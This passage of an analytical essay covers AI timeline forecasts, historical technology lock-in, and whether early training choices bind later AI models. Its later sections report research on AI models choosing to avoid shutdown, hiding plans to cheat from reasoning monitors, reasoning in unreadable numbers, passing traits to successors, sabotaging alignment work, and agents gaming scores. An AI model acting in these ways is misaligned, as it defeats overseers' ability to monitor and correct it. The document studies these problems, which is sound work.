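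The evidence on r is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can raise the pace once without raising it again, so the acceleration is weaker evidence that r is below 1 than it seems. METR's doubling time was 89 days in January and is now about 110 days (3.6 months). The tasks changed in between, but the figures don't show the doublings getting shorter.

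Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration have been going up. The company's report on the model Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and METR reached 1.9 because it added data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). OpenAI's pace looks much closer to normal. iXBT reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's figure of 14. OpenAI's researchers say that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them thinks he is still the better judge of which ideas deserve attention but isn't at all sure that this will last.

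### The updates of late 2026

After METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, several people moved their forecasts earlier. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that hugely transformative events might be months away instead of years.

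These updates are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share sources. Häggström had begun shortening his timelines the week before, but he shortened them further after an interview with Christiano, who was also behind Hinton's 18-month figure. The others rely on Anthropic's internal data, so if those data are misleading, several of the forecasts fail together. That doesn't make the updates wrong, since METR's report was new information and people who had expected little acceleration were right to change their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

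The results on OpenAI's real tasks appeared two weeks after METR's report and suggest the opposite. They seem to have changed fewer minds, perhaps because Naam's calculation has had less time to circulate, or because people who follow AI closely are more used to being surprised by speed.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. An AI did so in July 2025. FRI has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

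Professionals who work on these measurements have done no better. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she considered this much too conservative, and by November Astra's horizon was about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. Another team measures the length of the tasks a model can do without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model does so well on the tasks.

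Predictions that the trend would slow have not come true yet either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly from a small base. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which is the rate METR reported in November, though the slowdown could still come in 2027.

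Forecasts of what AI will do in the world have more often been too fast. Kokotajlo's reputation rests on "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to him, he got nearly everything right up to early 2025. Two of the errors it lists were events that came sooner than he predicted: American limits on chip exports to China, and an AI that beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy. But he also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen.

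The measurable predictions for 2025 in "AI 2027" came true at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, according to a review by its own team. If that rate had held for everything after April 2025, the superintelligence forecast for early 2028 would arrive in the second half of 2029. Tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian report based on *The Guardian*, says that Kokotajlo, around the turn of the year, described progress as somewhat slower than in the scenario and said his own timelines had been longer than 2027 even when he published it. A risk specialist quoted there said that many people had moved their dates later over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. Ten months later, many were moving their dates earlier.

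By November 2026, AI development was ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario in one way and behind it in another. On thezvi's reading, METR's doubling at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because Anthropic's acceleration comes mainly from people using AI as an assistant, which can be very useful without finishing long tasks alone. But "AI 2027" has the speedup and the long tasks arriving together, and its later steps need AI that does long tasks without help.

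### Planning without a date

These forecasts should not be averaged, because some are for automated AI research and others are for AI that outperforms nearly every professional. Their spread does rule out some confident claims. The trend does not prove that the window closes in 2027, since that conclusion depends on a value for H* that no one has justified. The claim that decades certainly remain is just as hard to defend, because the expert panel with the latest dates has a record of underestimating progress on tests, and its 2050 date is for a more demanding capability than most of the dangers people want to prevent would require.

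The record suggests that which dates to trust depends partly on the danger. For tasks where success is easy to check and failure has few consequences, as in much hacking, forecasts based on benchmarks are the better guide, and the dates they predict have tended to be too late. For dangers that require an AI to run long projects reliably with nobody correcting it, OpenAI's figures are more relevant and leave more time. A takeover of the kind Christiano describes would involve some of both kinds of work, which is one reason his range is so wide.

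Decision-makers can often estimate the lead time L more easily than T. A company can find out how long it takes to secure its servers, and a legislature knows how long its last technology law took. If the short forecasts have even a one-in-five chance of being right, a three-year measure started today has about the same chance of arriving too late, while a six-month measure would probably still arrive in time.

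## Whether early design choices were binding in other technologies

Advanced AI has little history, so much of the evidence for the second premise, that early choices are hard to undo, comes from older technologies. Some kept an early design for a century or more, while others got effective safety features decades late.

### What holds a design in place

Puffert's survey for the Economic History Association, *Path Dependence*, begins with the simplest reason early choices persist, which is sunk cost. A company that has paid for an obsolete machine will keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. This effect ends when the machine wears out.

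A design choice can outlast the original equipment when new parts have to be compatible with old ones. Railway wheels have to fit the track, and railways almost never replace all of both at once, so new wheels and track have to match the existing gauge. George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where he had worked. More than half of the world's railways still use it, although none of the original equipment survives in service and most engineers have favoured a wider gauge.

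A design also improves with use, because engineers learn from the machines people run. A popular design therefore gets cheaper and more reliable while competing designs do not.

Laws and property rights can also keep an old design in use. British railways carried coal in small wagons that the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked in 1915 as "silly little bobtailed carriages". Puffert cites an estimate that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But the collieries owned many of the small wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the small wagons had gone. These wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines following the Second World War.

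### Arthur's adoption model

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a small early lead can decide which design wins. He presented the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published its best-known version in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

Suppose that buyers arrive one at a time and choose between designs A and B. Half of them prefer A. They value A at 10 plus its number of users, and B at 6 plus its number of users. The other half have the reverse taste. At first everyone buys their favourite. But if A has 10 users and B has 15, people who prefer A now value it at 20 and B at 21, so they buy B. In general, they switch when

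6 + n_B > 10 + n_A, or n_B − n_A > 4

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of users of A and B. Once either one leads by five users, everyone buys it from then on.

If the next buyer is equally likely to be of either kind, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. It takes 25 buyers on average for one design to get five ahead, and each design is equally likely to do so first. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes, but not their order of arrival, could predict that one design would take over but not which.

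In the model, a window can close because the subsidy needed to bring people who prefer A back to it grows as more buyers choose B. When B has just reached a lead of five, a subsidy slightly above 1 would be enough. After another 100 buyers have chosen B, it would have to exceed 101.

In this version neither design is better, since half of the buyers get their favourite whichever wins. In Arthur's other example, buyers settle on the design that is worse in the long run. Everyone values A at 10 at first, plus 1 for every ten users, and B at 4, plus 3 for every ten users. Each successive buyer chooses A. If they had all chosen B instead, it would have matched A's value at 30 users, and at 90 it would have been worth 31 against A's 19.

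These results depend on the strong assumptions that buyers can't wait and that they consider only how many people have already chosen a design, not how many will. Another assumption is that nobody owns either design, so nobody can promote it. The benefits of more users are also assumed never to run out. If they did, both designs might survive. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that an owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that the owner would have to know in advance that B would turn out better, and people seldom know that about a new technology.

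Lock-in can happen even when a technology's owners plan ahead. Sony and JVC both worked hard to make their video recorders the standard in the 1970s and 1980s. Once JVC's VHS took the lead, other manufacturers and distributors backed it partly because they saw others doing so. VHS tapes also played for longer, so VHS may well have been the better product for most buyers.

### How much QWERTY costs

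The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters of his typewriter in the 1870s partly to stop its keys from jamming, a problem that later machines did not have. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and students learned the layout that offices had bought. August Dvorak's keyboard of the 1930s never got more than a small following, although Arthur (1983) repeated a report that it was 35 percent faster.

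Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, attacked the evidence for Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY. Much of it went back to a 1944 US Navy test with fourteen typists. *The Dvorak Keyboard* gives Dvorak's own account, in which the typists needed an average of 52 hours of training to match their old speeds. Dvorak had patented the keyboard, so he was not a neutral source. In the 1950s the US government commissioned another test from Earle Strong, who trained one group of typists on Dvorak and gave another group of equal ability extra training on QWERTY. *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that the Dvorak group took 100 hours to regain their old speed and then showed no advantage.

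Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage range from 2 to about 10 percent. At 5 percent, a typist would have to type for roughly 2,000 hours to make up for 100 hours of retraining. That might be worthwhile for a professional, but most people would not bother. Almost any computer can now switch to Dvorak in its settings, but hardly anyone does this.

Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the loss from using QWERTY is small. They did not refute David's account of how it won, because they never showed that manufacturers offered enough training of their own to offset the schools. So although QWERTY is good evidence that people will put up with a slightly worse design, it is poor evidence that they would be unable to replace a very bad one.

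Critics of path dependence argue that if a much better design were available, someone would usually profit by getting people to switch. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that critics had misunderstood what path dependence implies for policy, and suggested that economists who resisted the idea were themselves stuck with an old intellectual investment. The critics' argument is also weaker when applied to safety. A slow keyboard mostly harms the person typing on it, but when a machine endangers bystanders, its owner may have little reason to pay for a safer one. The market can therefore leave a bad design in place even when replacing it would benefit society overall.

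### A submarine reactor on land

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water both to cool the reactor and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the success of this "light-water" design to the US Navy, which developed it to drive submarines. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had worked on the navy's reactors, therefore had a large head start when a civilian market appeared.

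Nobody had shown that light-water reactors were the best choice for power stations. A 1954 summary of cost studies put electricity from one light-water design at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, from a fast breeder reactor at 6.5, and from a sodium-graphite reactor at 10.3. According to the summary, even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted more research before building Shippingport, the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, but it lost that argument because the US government wanted to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology during the Cold War.

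The two companies then offered to build stations at a fixed price and cover any overruns themselves. Between 1962 and 1965 American utilities ordered 13 stations, with little operating experience to go on. In 1968 the average light-water reactor on order was to produce 926 megawatts, while the largest that had run for at least a year produced 200. Experience then strengthened light water's lead by lowering costs. Cowan cites an estimate that completing a first plant reduced the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing a second reduced it by another 4 percent.

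No one can know whether light water blocked safer and cheaper alternatives, as *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) claims, because the alternatives never got as much money or practice. Cowan's own evidence is mixed. Canada developed heavy-water reactors, which had a better operating record on average, and Britain's gas-cooled reactors were performing very well by the late 1980s, so a country willing to pay for a different design could have one. But Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* agrees with Cowan that light water was chosen mostly for reasons outside the technology, and says that one light-water type is still dominant among reactors under construction.

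This is the best case for the second premise, since the stakes were high and the design has lasted for more than half a century. It also shows the risk of acting early, because officials in a hurry committed to a design before they could compare it with the others. That is the ignorance half of the Collingridge dilemma. Some improvement was still possible within the design. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators made operators add equipment and improve training at reactors that were already running.

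### What the Morris worm showed

Bommasani and colleagues treat the internet's early security flaws as a case of lock-in. One warning came in 1976, when an article in *ACM Computing Surveys* documented 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000 and suggested ways to make systems more secure.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He apparently wanted to count the machines on the internet. The worm spread out of control and within a day had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Morris tried to stop it but failed. He became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and was sentenced to probation, a fine and community service. Bommasani and colleagues point out that punishing him left the underlying weaknesses in place. By about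 2002 many more companies and agencies had a stake in how the network worked.

The worm is weaker evidence for lock-in than this account suggests. It got in mainly through bugs in two common programs and through weak passwords, and programmers had fixes for the bugs within days. Email is a better example because its original protocol let senders claim any address. Engineers have since added ways to check the sender, but forged messages still get through, partly because a mail service that rejected every message it couldn't verify would also reject genuine mail.

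The size of the loss is also unclear. Bommasani and colleagues say the missed chance to secure the internet costs the United States millions of dollars a year, and in the next sentence put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Neither figure measures how much a more secure early design would have saved. A network with strict identity checks might have grown more slowly, and people would still have written software with bugs.

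### Safety that came later

Engineers and governments have also added safety features to technologies that were already in wide use. For example, they fitted existing nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code.

| Later fix | How long it took | What it cost | Who could compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of web traffic | About 22 years, from Netscape's first public version in 1995 to half of page loads in Firefox in early 2017 | Extra computing, and yearly certificate fees for each site until free certificates arrived in 2015 | Nobody for the whole web, though browser makers could put pressure on sites |
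| Seat belts in US cars | 9 years from Volvo's three-point belt (1959) to a federal requirement for new cars (1968), and about 20 more until half of front-seat occupants wore them | A small part of the price of a car, plus the cost of enforcement | The federal government for carmakers, the states for drivers |
| Locks on US nuclear weapons | About 8 years from the first weapons in Europe (1954) to President Kennedy's order (1962), and until the 1990s for a comparable control on submarines | Little compared with the weapons, but officers feared delay in a war | The president |

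Web encryption took longest, although the basic technique was available almost from the start. It works as an extra layer between existing protocols, so nobody had to rebuild the internet, and each site could adopt it without waiting for the others. But most site owners saw little reason to pay for it. That changed after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013 and the non-profit Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away. In 2015 the US government ordered encryption, but only for its own sites. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser started labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure".

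Congress could require seat belts by regulating a few large carmakers, and each belt protected its wearer whatever other drivers did. Getting people to wear them was harder. Under a federal rule, most 1974 models would not start until the people in front had buckled up, and drivers hated this so much that Congress abolished the rule that same year. State laws requiring belt use, beginning with New York's in 1984, worked better. Bommasani and colleagues list seat belts as an example of successful governance. This is evidence against the idea that safety measures must come early, because Americans had been buying mass-produced cars for half a century before Congress acted.

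Members of Congress who visited Europe in 1960 found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop the allies from using them. Because the US government owned those weapons, President Kennedy could order locks for them without persuading buyers or passing a law. He had no such authority over other countries' weapons, and Britain's own air-dropped bombs relied on a simple key until the last of them left service in 1998.

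### What separates the two groups

The later fixes were compatible with what people already had. Drivers kept their roads and petrol stations, and website owners kept their pages. A new track gauge or reactor type would have meant replacing equipment that still worked, and often retraining the people who ran it. The coal wagons show that even replacement is possible when one owner controls the whole system. Email has no single owner, so engineers who want to change it have to persuade thousands of organisations.

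A shock can also make an entrenched design easier to replace. Puffert describes farmers who stayed with chemical pesticides because spray drifting in from neighbouring fields killed the insects needed for biological control. New or pesticide-resistant pests sometimes broke that pattern.

These cases can't show how often lock-in happens. Economists picked the keyboard and the reactor because those designs seemed to be stuck, and the later fixes appear here because they succeeded. The cases are more useful for working out what to look for in AI.

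Frontier AI has some of the features that made late fixes possible in other technologies. A few companies build the most capable models and run them on their own servers, so they can replace a model for all their users at once. They also release new models every few months, so the money spent on any one model doesn't tie them to it for long. A government could regulate these companies much as Congress regulated carmakers. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from the internet because developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its deployment.

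Other features of AI make later changes harder. Developers cannot alter copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded, and a government cannot order changes to a foreign company's models, just as Kennedy could not put locks on British bombs. Learning by use is also strong in AI, because chips, software and researchers' skills all develop around the designs that companies already train. The race between companies resembles the early reactor market, in which utilities ordered large plants before anyone had operated one.

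Public reaction could strengthen or weaken lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, includes lock-in among the social forces that will shape AI, but criticises scenarios in which every feedback makes matters worse and nobody organises resistance. He expects some paths to branch or reverse. Arthur's model also leaves out resistance, since its buyers never campaign against the winning design.

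The greatest difference between these cases and AI is the time available. Even the nuclear locks took about eight years, longer than any of the estimates in the previous section's table of how soon AI might do a working month or year of research. A company can update a model much faster than a country can replace its cars, but web encryption was also software, and it took two decades because site owners had little reason to hurry. A safety measure for AI could spread in weeks if the companies wanted it or a government required it, provided that it can be added to an existing model as a seat belt can be added to a car. That depends on how much of the model's early training persists after the measure is added.

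## Whether early design choices bind later AI systems

Post-training is much cheaper to repeat than pre-training, which is a reason to expect choices made in pre-training to bind and those made in post-training to be easy to change. Experiments mostly support this for what a model knows, but much less for how it behaves.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some safeguards work best if developers put them in place before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a large collection of training text to remove biology that might be relevant to weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models were small, with 6.9 billion weights, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens.

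The filter used less than 1 percent as much computation as training. It searched every document for words on a list and flagged those that contained at least two. A small language model could then review the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped this review and discarded all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the total. Models trained on the filtered data did about as well on general knowledge as one trained on unfiltered data, but they did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the removed biology.

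The team then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. One post-training safeguard failed even when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not affect the filtered models.

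The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when given a document that contained it, and none of the defences the team tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much for a determined attacker. They expect good training text to be a bigger obstacle, since even the fairly harmless test material they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

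Leaving the knowledge out is much easier to reverse than leaving it in, because a company can later supply the missing knowledge in documents to users it trusts. It can't reliably remove knowledge it left in without pre-training a new model, and if it has published the weights, copies of the old model will stay in use. It can still filter the training data for its next model.

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on scientific facts. Other teams removed toxic text from their training data and got models that were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a precise scientific fact can be filtered out by removing the few documents that contain it, whereas a willingness to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact.

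### Training on stories about AI

A model's training text also includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. If models learn from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave, it could make them more likely to do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model as small as those in *Deep Ignorance*. The first learned from ordinary text, and the second from the same text with most of the writing about AI removed. For the other two, the team added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

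Each version then faced thousands of situations with two possible actions. The bad action was always one that would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered only some of these situations.

| Training text | Bad action chosen, situations the documents dealt with | Bad action chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
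| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect survived later training. All four versions went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Afterwards, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version that had learned from ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version with good examples. This improvement came with a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on general tests.

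Developers don't have to make this choice early, even though the result looks like evidence that early choices bind. Tice and colleagues also took a model that had finished pre-training on ordinary text and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the good stories. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the version trained with good stories throughout. A full training run took about 20,000 chip-hours on high-end chips. A billion tokens is one 550th of such a run, so adding the stories late would take about 36 chip-hours.

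After post-training, the version trained with the bad stories behaved better than the version trained on ordinary text, which is even harder to reconcile with early lock-in. This may be because post-training can more easily target bad behaviour that the model has already learned to recognise.

These results may not hold for frontier models. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than working for hours with real tools. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those faults might have erased the difference between the versions.

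### Why late training wears off

Post-training uses far less data than pre-training, which makes it cheap to repeat but also easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. A model is elastic if a small amount of further training can return it almost to how it behaved before its safety training. They compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls, the stiff spring stretches a little and the soft one a lot. The large pre-training dataset corresponds to the stiff spring, and the small post-training dataset to the soft one:

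N₁ × Δ₁ = N₂ × Δ₂

N is the size of a dataset, and Δ is how far later training moves the model's predictions away from it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the main stage of post-training used about 4 billion tokens, roughly 1/140 of the number used in pre-training. By this rule, later training on other data would damage the model's fit to its post-training data about 140 times as much as its fit to its pre-training data.

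Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on models of several types and sizes. With further training, the models' good behaviour deteriorated quickly until it was close to its level after pre-training, then changed more slowly. Models with more safety training reverted faster. The effect was also stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data, which is worrying because frontier models are large and are trained on a lot of data.

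The figure of 140 should not be taken literally, because its derivation treats a model as if it learned from all its data at once, so that only the quantities matter. The order matters too: Tice and colleagues found that, in models that had not yet been post-trained, their stories changed behaviour more when they came near the end of pre-training.

Elasticity can both hinder and help efforts to make models safe. If pre-training leaves a model with bad tendencies, safety training may cover them up without removing them. But a fault that first appears in post-training, such as flattering users, should be comparatively easy to remove. Good tendencies from pre-training should also be harder to lose, though the evidence for this is mixed. The models pre-trained on good stories kept most of the benefit through harmless further training, but the stories did not protect them against emergent misalignment,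 in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

Any later training could weaken a model's safety training, even if it is meant only to make the model better at spreadsheets. The company therefore has to test the model again each time, which it can't do for other people's copies of an open-weight model.

Post-training may also have more lasting effects as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning. In the spring analogy, a larger post-training dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring. Christiano complains that this stage teaches models to cheat, and by the same reasoning the cheating would become harder to remove. This is an extrapolation, because Ji and colleagues published their study before reinforcement learning on this scale began.

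### Reasoning that people can read

Today's reasoning models reason in ordinary words, an approach developers adopted because it makes models better at hard problems. It also lets a person, or another model, read the reasoning and stop a bad plan before the model carries it out. The text is an incomplete record. When Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions with hints in 2025, the model mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases in which it used one. On long problems, however, the model needs the text to keep track of intermediate results, so the important steps are more likely to appear there.

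Developers could lose the ability to spot misbehaviour in a model's reasoning if they reward the model for how that reasoning looks. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed it. Developers can instead score only what the model does, leave even rude or embarrassing reasoning alone, and show customers a summary. A developer who regrets rewarding the look of the reasoning can go back to a copy of the model from before that training and repeat everything since then, though this is expensive.

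Developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning by letting it reason in numbers instead of words. At each step, a language model computes a long list of numbers and reduces it to one token. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, the choice of one carries at most log2(100,000), or about 17 bits of information. A list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. In 2024, researchers at Meta built a small model that passed the list to the next step without reducing it to a token. A large model of this kind might reason better, but people couldn't read its reasoning. In "AI 2027", the leading company makes this change to gain capability.

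A company could return to reasoning in words with its next model, but that model might be weaker than those of rivals that kept the new design. As in Arthur's model of adoption, going back would become harder as more tools and experience built up around the new design. A promise to keep reasoning readable is therefore easiest to make before anyone depends on the alternative. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly urged developers to measure how well they can monitor their models' reasoning and to consider this in design decisions, though the appeal is not binding.

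Written reasoning can also become less useful even if neither change happens, because GPT-6 Astra can probably already do many 15-minute tasks without it. On such tasks, the model might write little reasoning for developers who rely on reading it.

### What a model passes to its successors

A model that helped make its replacement still has influence after it is replaced, for example through training data. Six language models wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents that Tice and colleagues used, and a seventh, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the test questions. One question, based on "AI 2027", was whether the model being tested would design its successor to follow the developers' goals or to preserve its own values.

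Traits can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect failed when the two models did not start from the same model, so the risk is mainly within one company's line of models.

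Models also write code that filters data, scores answers and monitors training, and a mistake in that code can affect every model trained with it. Such a mistake should be easier to find than a flaw in the weights, because people can read code and test it piece by piece. But companies like Anthropic are producing code much faster, which leaves less time to check each line.

Developers also hope that each generation of models will help people do the safety research for the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe three ways this could fail. A model could sabotage the research. People and models might find no solution, in which case the developers would at least know they had none. The paper concentrates on the third, in which the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor models notice, so the developers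 are confident in a system they have failed to align. Bowkis and colleagues think this is a real danger because important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to check.

How far such errors build up depends on whether later generations correct them. Suppose that each new generation has a 5 percent chance of acquiring a serious flaw, and that flaws never go away. The chance of avoiding one for ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, and it keeps falling. Now suppose that each generation acquires a flaw with probability p if the last one was sound, and loses an inherited flaw with probability c. In the long run, the share of generations with the flaw is

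p / (p + c)

With p at 5 percent and c at 50 percent, this is about 9 percent. If c is also 5 percent, it is 50 percent. LeCun's argument that language models must drift off course in effect assumed that c was zero, as does anyone who says that flaws in AI must accumulate. Nobody knows either number for real systems. The worry about undetected errors is that c could be very low for the flaws that matter most.

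### Ten faults and their repair

Some evidence suggests that developers can correct faults late, and that AI can do much of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and making unsupported claims. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to post-train a small open-weight model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

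The score on each test measured what fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the attempt closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which penalises a method that does badly on any one test. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero. An attempt also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

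For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test hidden from the agents. It usually also helped in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke the fault. But the agents did not eliminate the faults. In two comparison runs on flattery, the full team of agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

The agents took about six hours on average to find methods that beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The cost difference is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer could afford to repeat this kind of repair for every new model.

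Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so a blind spot in that model could affect every step and let an error go undetected.

It is less clear whether the fixes would work on more capable systems. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the researchers had to apply the training again to each larger model. Agents also reduced all ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion weights, though each run took a week.

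In the test closest to real succession, Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's safety training, scored 72 percent. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the agents had been trying to raise their score on that same audit. The two models are also only 2 points apart on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The result is weak evidence that a model could repair one far more capable than itself.

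Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The work on elasticity makes this the most important gap, because 2,400 examples is a tiny dataset and larger models are more elastic. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to appear only when a model works for days at a time. Each attempt to repair those faults would take much longer, and safety could improve more slowly than capability.

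### Models, methods and habits

Frontier companies replace their models every few months, so a flaw in one model that its company controls is unlikely to be locked in for long. But a new version may retain early design choices, because a company can build several versions on the same pre-training, and outsiders often can't tell when this has happened.

Design methods outlast the individual models built with them. Nearly all leading language models still use some form of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the chips and software of the day. The transformer suits chips that do many calculations at once. A competing design might need new chips and years of refinement before anyone could tell whether it was safer or better. Methods that work with the existing design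 can spread much faster. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and within about a year most of its main competitors had their own. A safety method that fits into ordinary training, such as adding good stories about AI to the training data, could spread just as quickly if companies wanted it.

The habits of a whole industry are harder to change, partly because no single company can do it. Jedlička describes leading AI research as concentrated in a few large companies, supported by banks, research organisations and government agencies. But he rejects the idea that technology sets its own course, borrowing the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

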